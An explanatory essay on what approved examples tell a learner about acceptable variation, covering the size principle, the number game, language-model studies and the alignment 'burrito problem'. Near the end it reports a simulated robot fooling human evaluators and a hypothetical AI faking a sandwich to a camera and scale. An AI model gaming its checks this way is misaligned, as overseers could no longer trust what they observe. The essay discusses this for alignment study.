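# What a set of approved examples tells an AI about acceptable variation

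## What examples can and cannot specify

People who want a particular kind of text from a language model can describe it or show the model outputs they already approve of. Showing is popular because most people can recognize a good reply well before they can write down what makes it good. But approved examples rarely come with an explanation of which features matter or how much a new output may differ from them. Computer scientists, statisticians and psychologists have all studied what a learner can reasonably conclude from such examples, and much of the answer depends on things that aren't in them.

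### Four readings of twenty replies

Suppose a company wants a model to answer its customers' emails. A manager picks twenty old replies she likes. Ten are about 30 words long and ten are about 90. All are in English and deal with deliveries. How long should the model's next reply be?

Perhaps the manager has an ideal length in mind and her picks scatter around it. This interpretation treats the examples as approximations of a target, a single best output. The obvious estimate of the ideal length is the average, so the model should aim for 60 words. That result is a bit absurd here because nobody approved a 60-word reply. The manager may hate replies of that length for being too long for a quick answer and too short to explain anything.

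Or perhaps the shortest and longest replies mark the limits of acceptable length, so any reply from 30 to 90 words is fine. On this reading, it would be acceptable for a model to write 45 words every time.

The model would be doing something wrong if the manager meant the examples to show how widely outputs should vary for the same request and how often each kind should come up. In that case, it should write a short reply about half the time and a long one the other half, which can only be tested by looking at a batch of replies.

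Whichever of these is right, we also need to know the lesson's scope, the range of situations it applies to. Does it cover complaints about a rude courier, or replies in Finnish, which often packs into one word what English spreads over several? Scope can also rule out the other readings. If the short replies all answered "where is my parcel?" and the long ones all explained customs charges, then length follows from the question, and the manager never approved different lengths for the same request.

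### What the examples leave out

Another twenty replies in the same two clusters would still be consistent with all of this. If the manager were picking at random from everything she'd accept, the persistent gap around 60 words would start to suggest that she doesn't accept replies of that length. This is the size principle, by which smaller categories that fit the examples gain support as randomly picked examples accumulate. Without the assumption of random picking, the gap might only reflect which replies were in the filing cabinet.

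An approved example can show that a guess was too narrow, but not that it was too wide. An approved 120-word reply would show that the 30-to-90 rule was too narrow, but a learner who mistakenly concluded that any length up to 500 words is fine would keep seeing approved replies that fit. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin formalized this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. They imagined a learner who sees one valid string after another from an unknown "language" (any set of strings) and must work out which language it is. For most collections of candidate languages, no procedure is guaranteed to settle on the right one.

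A language model doesn't have to name the rule. It only has to produce outputs that obey it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether a generator can meet two requirements as its training set grows. It should output only valid strings, and it should be able to output every valid string it hasn't yet seen. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that the first requirement alone is achievable for any countable collection of candidates. In the extreme case, a model could meet it by only ever writing one safe sentence. Meeting both requirements is impossible for most collections, at least for a large class of generators that includes next-word predictors. If the training set also includes examples labeled as invalid, both become achievable for any countable collection.

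This result is strong, but it concerns infinite languages, ever-growing training sets and a sharp line between valid and invalid outputs. A set of twenty emails about parcels is very different. "Breadth" in the theorem means only that every valid output is possible, with no requirement on how often each appears, so the result is much more relevant to boundaries than to spread.

Despite these caveats, I think a rejected example can show the limits of acceptable variation in a way that even many approved examples can't. Anyone who has tried to brief a new colleague will probably recognize this.

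If the manager rejects a 60-word draft because of its length, that rules out both the 60-word target and the simple 30-to-90-word range. Her rejection doesn't show whether short and long replies should be equally common, and if she gives no reason, length may not have been the problem.

Stating the rule fills some of that gap, and explaining the reason for it fills more. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, compares a bare ban on ellipses with one that explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. A model given that reason can infer that emoticons are probably a bad idea too.

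An AI also needs to know how someone chose the examples. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey a similar problem, in which some positive cases are labeled and all other cases are unlabeled. Medical records, for example, list diagnosed diseases, but a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. An unlabeled case is either a true negative or a positive that nobody labeled, and telling these apart requires an assumption, often about how someone selected the labeled cases. A convenient assumption is that every positive case was equally likely to be selected, so that the labeled cases are representative of all the positives. If that assumption is false, the proportions in the labeled set can differ from those among all the positives. For example, if the manager is twice as likely to save a long acceptable reply as a short one, and half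 the replies she saves are short, then two-thirds of all acceptable replies are short.

People draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on how they think the examples were chosen. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) told 184 adults that three kinds of living thing, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, shared an unfamiliar biological property, and asked how likely it was that all mammals had it. Half the participants read that someone had deliberately chosen the three to illustrate the variety of things with the property. The other half read that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. On the same target questions, the deliberate-choice group gave an average rating of 4.33 on a seven-point scale, and the random group 5.23. Presumably a helpful person who meant "all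 mammals" would have included a less similar animal, such as a whale. The two groups also saw different filler questions, designed to reinforce the cover story, so the description of how the examples were chosen may not account for the whole difference.

### How examples reach a language model

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Picking at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and it's why the same request can get different replies. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where each piece is as long as its token is probable. "Greedy" decoding always picks the most probable token instead. A setting called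 temperature adjusts the probabilities before the pick. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to about 69% and 31%.

So a model may have learned both of the manager's clusters and still show only one, because of how the software samples its outputs. Users can't always change this, because several frontier models now accept only the default sampling settings, according to Aboulalaâ.

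The probabilities depend on the stage of training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it is given. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

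Approved examples can enter this process by three routes. The quickest is the prompt. In-context examples, also called few-shot examples, are part of the text the model reads before it answers, and they don't change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic recommends them for steering format, tone and structure, and advises varying them enough that Claude doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". Length is an easy pattern to pick up. In *LittleLearner* (2026), a small model saw worked solutions to the same arithmetic questions in several styles, from bare equations to full prose. Its answers became longer or shorter to match, but none of the styles fixed its poor performance on material beyond elementary school.

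Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make the supplied outputs more probable. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. (OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, but fine-tuning remains a standard stage in building assistants.) The guide's sample file illustrates the scope problem. It has ten requests for the weather, each in a different American city, and all ten approved responses ask for the temperature in Celsius. The examples don't specify whether a model trained on them should use Celsius everywhere or only for weather in the United States, where hardly anyone uses it. The choice of Celsius probably means nothing, because the file is there to show a data format, but nothing in the file indicates this.

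The remaining route is preference data, judgments that one output is better than another for the same prompt. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual procedure: people rank several responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses that score well. Lambert stresses that this also gives the model examples of what to avoid, which fine-tuning on approved outputs doesn't. However, the losing response may have been acceptable but second best.

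### Mean, mode and distribution

What a program learns from a fixed set of examples depends on how its training scores mistakes. Suppose half of the manager's approved replies have a length of 30 and half have a length of 90. A program must predict the length with a single number, and its penalty is the square of its error. If it guesses 30, it is right half the time and off by 60 otherwise, for an average penalty of 1,800. If it guesses 60, it is off by 30 every time, for a penalty of 900. Every other guess has a higher average penalty, so squared error leads the program to predict the mean, even though no approved reply has that length.

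Engineers who train robots and cars by imitation know this problem well. At an intersection some drivers turn left and some turn right, and *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) warns that the average of separate, sensible actions may be a bad one. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the error that remains even for the best single prediction into variation within each kind of action and variation between the kinds. For the emails, if every reply has exactly 30 or 90 words, the whole error of 900 is variation between the kinds. Better prediction can't remove this error, because it comes from asking for one number.

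If each guess is scored only as right or wrong, the best guess is the mode, the most common outcome. If the set had eleven short replies and nine long ones, the program should predict "short" every time, just as it would if the nine long ones were removed.

Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy, a score that rewards matching the whole distribution of outcomes. The model assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that occurred. If eleven of twenty replies are short and nine are long, the average penalty is lowest when the model assigns 55% to short and 45% to long. Assigning more than 55% to short replies raises the average penalty.

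It differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let P be the manager's original set, half short and half long, and let Q be a model that writes short replies 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the model also wrote half short and half long replies. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The direction matters a good deal because, as the model's share of long replies approaches zero, the first figure grows without limit, while the swapped one never exceeds about 0.69.

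*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence, which grows without limit as the model's probability for a demonstrated response approaches zero. This pushes the model to cover everything in the demonstrations. The reverse KL divergence tolerates dropping a cluster of demonstrations, which can be an advantage for someone who wants to imitate some aspects of them and discard others.

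In theory, then, fine-tuning on the twenty emails should preserve both clusters, but twenty examples don't determine how much probability a network gives to lengths in between. Aboulalaâ points out that the objective doesn't penalize giving probability to outputs absent from the data. This is only partly true, because probabilities sum to one, so any probability given to 60-word replies reduces the share for 30- and 90-word replies. Even so, the model may well produce some 60-word replies. Preference training instead typically maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, which tends to concentrate probability on the preferred responses.

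### Counting variation in text

The spread of twenty word counts is easy to compute, but most of what people care about in a reply has no such scale. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks and concluded that text has "no agreed-upon units of variation". The interviewees did think in roughly statistical terms. They wanted to know what a typical output looked like, how much outputs varied, and which rare ones might cause trouble. Without a measure, they read anywhere from a handful to hundreds of outputs and formed an opinion, a method one of them called an "impression test".

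One interviewee had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido. Whether those stories count as similar depends on whether the person wanted different plots or different names. Interviewees who needed consistency wanted the meaning to stay the same while the wording varied.

The same team ran into the problem in its follow-up experiments. To test whether people could tell which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, the researchers counted the set from the higher temperature as the correct answer. Yet when they asked a model to name a Greek god at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus and varied only the wording. Those answers become more diverse as the temperature rises if diversity is measured by the number of distinct words, but not if it is measured by the number of different gods.

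For answers as short as a name, one can check how often two of them match, which is the idea behind the collision ratio. For longer text, one must first decide what counts as a difference. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) define this separately for eight kinds of task. Two solutions to a math problem differ if they use different strategies, two stories differ if they have different plots, settings or similar elements, and two answers to a question with a single correct answer shouldn't differ in any way that matters.

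In a small study to check this against human judgment, eleven people marked each of 105 pairs of responses as meaningfully different or not. A measure based on word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with the majority verdict. One based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, reached 0.78, and language models given the definition for the relevant kind of task reached 0.90 or more. The people agreed with one another 99% of the time about questions with one right answer, but only 74% of the time about creative writing.

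## The number game: guessing a rule from a few examples

Whole numbers are convenient for studying how people infer a rule from a few approved examples, because it is easy to check whether 32 is a power of two, whereas it can be hard to say whether two stories differ in a way that matters. In the late 1990s the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum asked his readers to imagine short computer programs that check whether a number fits a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". In his task, the number game, a player sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit it too. The player never sees an example of a number that doesn't fit.

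If the only example is 60, the concept could be almost anything. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, describe two ways the game might continue. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the concept is probably multiples of 10, so 20 should fit and 53 shouldn't. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, the number 53 should fit and 20 shouldn't, because the examples have little in common except that they are close together. People seem to switch quite easily between following a rule and judging by similarity, and Tenenbaum wanted one theory that covered both.

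### Seven powers of two against fifty even numbers

His theory starts with a list of hypotheses, each a set of numbers that the concept might cover. "Even numbers" is one hypothesis and "everything from 20 to 30" is another. Every hypothesis has a prior probability, or how plausible it is before any examples, and a likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if that hypothesis is right. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and rescaling the results so that they sum to one gives the posterior probability, or how plausible each hypothesis is after the examples.

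Take the set 2, 16 and 4, an example from Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. All three are even and all three are powers of two. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, but only 7 powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). If the program picks at random from the numbers that fit, it will produce a 2 with probability 1/7 under the powers-of-two hypothesis and 1/50 under the even-numbers hypothesis. So the first example already favors powers of two by 50/7, or about 7 to 1, and each later example multiplies the ratio by the same amount. In general, for a set X of n examples that all belong to a hypothesis h with |h| members,

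$$P(h\mid X)\;\propto\;P(h)\times\frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

and the posterior is zero if any example falls outside h. The exponent is the size principle in mathematical form. It would be quite a coincidence for a program that outputs any even number to hit three powers of two in a row.

To judge a new number, the learner doesn't have to settle on one hypothesis. It adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include the number:

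$$P(y\text{ fits}\mid X)=\sum_{h\,:\,y\in h}P(h\mid X)$$

Suppose these two hypotheses are the only ones and have equal priors. Both include 8, so 8 is certain to fit. Only the even numbers include 12, so the probability that 12 fits is about 12% after the first example and 0.3% after the third. The theory thus produces graded judgments from all-or-nothing rules. If the hypotheses include many overlapping intervals, the same calculation gives probabilities that fall gradually with distance from the examples, which looks a lot like similarity.

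The prior also affects which rule a player favors. A player who initially thinks that even numbers are ten times as plausible as powers of two will still slightly prefer even numbers after seeing the 2, but will favor powers of two by 36 to 1 after all three examples. Without a prior, the size principle would favor rules that are too narrow. The hypothesis "2, 4, 16 and nothing else" has only three members, so the examples are nearly 13 times as probable under it as under powers of two. People ignore it because it's such an implausible rule, which the theory represents with a very low prior. Some tasks do call for staying that close to the examples, but a player who did so here would never guess that any other number fits the rule.

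### When somebody else chose the numbers

The calculation depends on the assumption that the program drew its examples from the concept, which psychologists call strong sampling. Suppose instead that a friend who is fond of powers of two types 2, 16 and 4 into a program that only answers yes or no, and it answers yes each time. The friend would have typed the same numbers whatever the concept was, so the fact that they are all powers of two reflects the friend's preference rather than the concept.

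In weak sampling, the examples are chosen independently of the concept, which only determines whether each one passes. The likelihood is then 1 for every hypothesis that includes all the examples and 0 for every other, regardless of how many numbers the hypothesis contains.

| Examples so far | Powers of two : even numbers, strong sampling | Powers of two : even numbers, weak sampling |
|---|---|---|
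| 2 | 7 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 2, 16 | 51 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 2, 16, 4 | 364 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

Under weak sampling, the probability that 12 fits stays at 50%, even after a hundred more powers of two from the same friend. A single "no" to 12 would reduce it to zero.

An AI's approved outputs can come from strong or weak sampling. The manager who picks emails at random from everything she'd accept is using strong sampling. A reviewer who approves drafts written by a model is much closer to weak sampling. If the model writes only short drafts, the approved set will contain only short replies, even if the reviewer would also have approved long ones. A learner that assumes strong sampling will mistake the model's tendency to write short drafts for the reviewer's preference.

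As the experiment with rabbits and raccoons suggested, people take this into account, though not reliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified. Even when strong sampling was explicit, they didn't follow the principle consistently.

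### How far people narrow down

The best evidence on the number game comes from a dataset that Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published in 2016. It covers 255 sets of one to four numbers, and for each set, people judged every number from 1 to 100. The study had 606 participants and collected about twelve judgments per question. Researchers have since reused the data to model human concepts and to test whether examples can steer a language model.

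As the theory predicts, people favor the smallest hypothesis more as the sets get larger, though less strongly than it predicts. Lake and colleagues tested Tenenbaum's full model, which has 5,084 hypotheses, on 51 of these sets. Its predictions correlated at 0.66 with the share of people who accepted each number. They then trained a neural network to imitate the model and adjusted the network using human answers to other sets, which raised the correlation to 0.81.

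After 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. The size principle alone would produce roughly this ratio, because there are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, and (50/16)² is about 10. People mostly miss the multiples of 6 or don't find them compelling, and the adjusted network's answers put "even numbers" at 0.46. After 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives multiples of 8 a probability of 0.89, while people also consider even numbers and numbers ending in 8. They also accept all the numbers in the 80s, which even the adjusted network fails to predict. Perhaps people answering a hundred questions just don't do much arithmetic. Whatever the reason, they seem to strongly favor a rule that is easy to notice over one that fits the examples more tightly.

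*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) raises more serious doubts with another analysis of the same data. It measures how far people's answers were from those of several Bayesian models, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The standard model scored 0.36. A version that ignored the size of each hypothesis, as weak sampling requires, scored slightly better, at 0.33. Keeping the size principle but adjusting the model's prior preference for rules over intervals improved the score to 0.30, so part of the original misfit came from the prior. Bazigaran and Sohn didn't tune the version that ignored size in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show that people disregard size. It does suggest that the size principle contributes less to human guesses than one would expect from the 364-to-1 calculation.

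In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested the principle outside the number game, using ratings of how similar pairs of things are. They treated the similarity of two animals, for example, as the sum of the weights of the features they share. The size principle predicts that a feature that applies to few animals should have more weight than one that applies to most of them. This was true in nearly every dataset they tried. The average correlation between the size of a feature and its weight was −0.43 in one group of 15 word categories and −0.63 in another group of 17 datasets, where −1 would be a perfect match with the theory. The strength of the effect varied a lot, even between nearly identical datasets, and they couldn't explain why.

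They also describe a derivation by Danielle Navarro and Andrew Perfors that doesn't rely on random sampling. In it, the size principle emerges when a learner looks for features whose members closely resemble one another. People may therefore give extra weight to narrow categories because those categories are useful, without assuming anything about where their examples came from. If so, they may do it even when the way the examples were chosen doesn't justify it.

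### Is it a coin or a pizza?

The size principle implies that a learner should be wary of anything outside a tight cluster of examples, and more lenient when the examples are scattered. A 1989 experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips seemed to show people reasoning this way. He asked them to imagine a round object about three inches across, a size halfway between their own estimates of the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. People tended to say the object was more similar to the quarter, but when asked which it was, they tended to choose the pizza. Quarters are all the same size, so none could be three inches across, whereas pizzas vary enough that one could be.

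People know a lot about coins and pizzas that they didn't learn from examples in the laboratory. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman also found in 1994 that people's judgments of similarity and category differed only when they had to explain their decisions aloud.

Stewart and Chater (2002), in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, removed background knowledge from the task. They showed 64 students circles with a dot somewhere on the edge. The dots were close together in one category, with a standard deviation of 11 degrees, and spread out in the other, with a standard deviation of 28 degrees. After learning eight examples of each, the students classified a dot halfway between the nearest members of the two categories, 28 degrees from each. That distance is about two and a half standard deviations for the tight category but one for the loose category, so a statistician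 who assumed bell curves would choose the loose one.

Students who saw the examples one at a time did the opposite, putting the dot in the tight category significantly more often than chance, even when they got a hint that one category had a greater spread. Their choices fit the theory that people compare a new item with remembered examples, because the midway dot is closer on average to the tightly packed ones. Students who saw all sixteen examples side by side, which made the spread easier to notice, were split evenly without the hint and favored the loose category with it.

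Later experiments have had mixed results. Seitz, Jarecki and Rieskamp (2023), in *Modeling the Category Variability Effect in an Exemplar-Similarity Framework*, review studies in which about three-quarters of participants favored the more variable category and others in which most people didn't. They then used a computer search to design a test that would separate the two possibilities as sharply as possible. Their 43 participants assigned the in-between shapes to the less variable category 71% of the time. Seitz and colleagues suggest that this category may have seemed more coherent. Their design differs somewhat from the coin and pizza example, because the less variable category sat in the middle of the more variable one, whose members were at the extremes.

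Averages may also hide differences between people. In *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli*, Yang and Wu (2014) proposed that mixing people with different strategies could make the effect disappear from group results. According to Seitz and colleagues, about 28% of their participants consistently chose the more variable category and another 28% the less variable one. The rest gave answers that depended on what they had just heard.

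These tasks all require a choice between two known categories, whereas approved examples usually describe only one. The two problems may have different solutions. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of the two problems make qualitatively different predictions.

*Multiple images captured from a single encounter do not promote face learning* studied a situation closer to that of approved examples. Participants who had seen highly varied pictures of a person were more willing to accept new pictures as showing the same person. They scored 0.47 on a measure of caution, compared with 0.70 for people who had seen a single picture and 0.83 for people who had seen several similar ones. The last two scores weren't reliably different, so while varied examples widened the range of pictures people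 accepted, there was no clear sign that several similar examples narrowed it more than a single one did.

### How language models have played it

Ellis (2023) gave GPT-4 the number game in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, and its answers were very different from people's. He did much better with a two-step system, in which a language model first proposed 50 to 100 possible concepts in plain English and a Bayesian calculation then weighed them against the examples. After he tuned its prior on human ratings, the system very closely matched the average judgments of Tenenbaum's original eight participants.

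Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether models would narrow their guesses without such help. The five models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tests used 146 sets from the number game and 181 sets of cities. Austin, Dallas and Houston are all American cities, but three cities drawn at random from the whole country would probably not all be in Texas. For each set, the researchers compared a model's yes and no answers with every hypothesis that fit the examples, and checked whether the answers moved toward the smallest hypothesis as they added examples.

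With a plain prompt, they mostly didn't. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions about numbers, while the majority of people answered yes to only 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. It made almost no mistakes when asked directly whether a number was prime, a square or a multiple of 7, so it wasn't held back by ignorance of arithmetic.

The results changed when the researchers listed the properties of every number in the prompt, such as that 96 is even, ends in 6 and is divisible by 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. GPT-4o then behaved much like people on the number game, favoring the smallest hypothesis more as the sets grew. Showing it two worked examples of the reasoning had a similar effect. The other models improved less evenly, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

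Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can be sensitive to suspicious coincidences when they are given the candidate hypotheses. That's plausible, and it fits with Ellis's success. But with the lists, a model could also use an easier strategy and answer no whenever the new number lacks a property that all the examples share. This would often pick out the smallest hypothesis without any reasoning about how the program chose its numbers. One way to test for this would be to keep the lists but tell the model that a friend picked the examples. A model that understood sampling should then generalize less narrowly.

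Bazigaran and Sohn found a model with the opposite problem. They gave all 255 sets to o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and asked about every number from 1 to 100 ten times. Its answers diverged from the standard Bayesian model by 0.56, compared with 0.36 for people. Most of the difference came from sets with a single example. People who see only 43 guess nearby numbers or a rule that 43 fits, while o1-mini accepted 43 and hardly anything else. With four examples, it was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

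To find out why, they removed parts of the Bayesian model and checked which version came closest to o1-mini. The closest, with a divergence of 0.42, was a maximum-likelihood version, which has no prior and doesn't average over hypotheses. It picks the one hypothesis under which the examples are most probable. The same version was the worst match for people, at 0.66. It could get stuck on a single number because the hypotheses include every interval between 1 and 100, even those with one member, and no hypothesis makes the example 43 more probable than the interval containing only 43 does. A sensible prior is supposed to rule out such a ridiculous concept. The good fit doesn't show that o1-mini calculates likelihoods, because a cautious habit of only confirming what the prompt states would look much the same.

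Those models were in use in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to have a different weakness. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a collection of 258 psychology experiments for comparing people and models, includes a number-game case with the examples 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of people thought that 41 was likely to come next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. The size principle favors the human answer. There are 50 odd numbers but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so with equal priors the three examples favor the interval by 8 to 1, and 41 is outside it. However, only eleven people answered this question, and Wu and colleagues chose it to illustrate severe disagreement, so it may not be typical.

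The unanimity is part of a wider pattern. Across the experiments, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much as answers from different people. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. Yet when Gemini was asked to estimate how people's answers would be distributed, its estimates captured human variation far better than its own answers did. On the text experiments, the median divergence from the human distribution was 0.11 for its estimates and 0.29 for its repeated answers.

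### Guessing a concept without a list of hypotheses

The Bayesian theory describes which guesses are reasonable, but a language model may reach its guesses in a different way. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (October 2026), Lepori, Johnston and colleagues looked for the process inside five small base models. They gave each model four words from a category, such as birds, sports or prime numbers, and confirmed that other members of the category became more probable as the next word.

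They then measured how a model's internal representation of the fourth word changed when the other three came before it. They could predict much of that change by averaging the four words' representations, as they are before the model has processed any context, and multiplying the average by a fixed matrix that strengthens some features and weakens others. The same matrix worked for categories they hadn't used to estimate it. It seems to capture general knowledge about which features are relevant, such as that whether a word names a bird usually matters more than whether its second letter is a vowel.

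A more flexible method, which could have adapted the weights to each set of examples, did no better. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models don't search through explicit hypotheses. Adding the measured changes to a model's internal state made words from the right category more probable, so the changes weren't just a side effect. However, the learned weights improved predictions of the output for only three of the five models. They made no difference for the fourth and worsened predictions for the fifth.

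The categories were familiar, and the recipe ignores word order, even though word order considerably affected the models. It's also unclear whether large assistants work the same way. If they do, that would help explain why models recognize a category so easily but handle its boundaries so differently from people. An average preserves what the examples have in common but loses much of the information about how scattered they were. It also doesn't include the number of examples, which was always four in Lepori and colleagues' main analyses. In the Bayesian calculation, the number of examples is the exponent, and it accounts for the whole difference between 7 to 1 and 364 to 1.

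## The burrito problem: staying close to approved examples

A wrong guess in the number game does no harm, but in the mid-2010s a small group of researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) started discussing a version in which a wrong guess could poison someone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, described it in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website of alignment ideas. The burrito problem is how to get a very capable AI, given only a handful of examples, to make a real burrito that a person can safely eat.

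In the burrito problem, an AI is a far better engineer than any human and can assemble food from atoms. Its owner shows it five safe burritos. Since it has never seen a poisoned one, the examples give it no reason to include "not poisonous" in its idea of a burrito. The simplest category that fits might be "a tortilla wrapped around organic matter", which includes many things that would kill whoever ate them. If the AI then searches that category for the cheapest burrito, or the one that fits the category best, it may well choose a deadly one.

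### A small category with room for one more

Yudkowsky illustrates the proposed remedy with numbers. Someone answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", but it also allows −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which have little else in common with the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" has nine members, and "primes from 3 to 19" has seven. The narrowest rule just lists 3, 5, 13 and 19, so it allows nothing new.

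A conservative concept is a compromise between these extremes. It is fairly simple, and within that limit it admits as little as possible. In a talk that *Open-Category Classification* quotes, Yudkowsky asked for a category with "as little area as possible" that still has room for a burrito that isn't molecularly identical to the five examples. The category is kept small because a bigger one has more room for something terrible, whereas the size principle favors small categories only because they make the examples more probable.

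*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how an AI can go wrong by learning either the simplest or the smallest concept that fits its examples. Suppose an AI has detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its owner wants a fairly average screwdriver. If it learns the simplest concept, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheap to make and still count as screwdrivers. If it learns the smallest possible concept, it might report that it can't make a screwdriver at all, because it can't copy any of the 10,000 to the precision of the scan.

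Conservatism wouldn't make an AI safe by itself. Yudkowsky applies it to an old proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simplest category that fits those examples might include molecule-sized smiley faces, and a powerful AI could make far more of those than of happy people. A conservative AI might stick to smiles on real people, but produce them with an existing drug such as heroin. That would still be awful, though closer to what anyone had in mind.

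### Why a list of poisons isn't enough

Showing the AI a poisoned burrito and marking it as unacceptable protects only against a danger that somebody has already thought of. If the poison is botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits the examples may now exclude botulinum toxin, but it needn't exclude ricin. If a burrito with ricin is added, the rule still needn't exclude radioactive iodine-131.

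The manager's rejection of a 60-word email was more useful because length is a single dimension and she already had it in mind. Burritos can be dangerous in a huge number of ways, some of which don't exist yet. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* argues that even millions of good and bad examples might fail, because humans or nature made every one of them and none contains a tiny self-replicating robot. A tasty burrito with such a robot inside would resemble the good examples in every other respect, so an AI that judges by overall similarity would classify it as good.

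Collecting strange counterexamples doesn't solve this either. Taylor and colleagues point out that people may struggle to label very weird objects, and that neural networks trained on many correctly labeled ones still make mistakes on others. With a conservative concept, the owner doesn't have to list the dangers. The positive examples happen not to be poisonous, radioactive or full of robots, so an AI that stays close to them should avoid all three.

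### What the camera can't see

Whether a new burrito is close to the approved examples depends on what the AI compares. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so if the AI learns a boundary around images of burritos, both will fall inside it, however tight it is. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary to apply to what causes the images, the burritos themselves, as the AI understands them.

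Something similar happened with a real system in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), where people trained simulated robots by choosing the better of two video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of them instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

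Better sensors help only until the AI finds a way to fool them. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system meant to put a sandwich in a room, where a camera and a scale check the result. The system could hold a photograph of a sandwich up to the camera and put a rock of the right weight on the scale. They suggest comparing situations by what the AI would observe later if it acted differently. Moving the camera would expose the photograph, so the fake would count as different from a real sandwich. This test fails if the AI connects itself to a convincing virtual reality, where the sandwich looks real from every angle. They discuss further restrictions to prevent this.

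The distinction also matters for text. A reply to a customer can match the approved emails in length and tone and still promise a made-up delivery date.

The AI's plan for making the burrito can also be more or less conservative. A conservative plan would be to buy ingredients and cook them, since that's how people usually make burritos. If the only good plan uses nanotechnology, the AI could flag that step and ask its owner to check it.

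### Measuring unnaturalness

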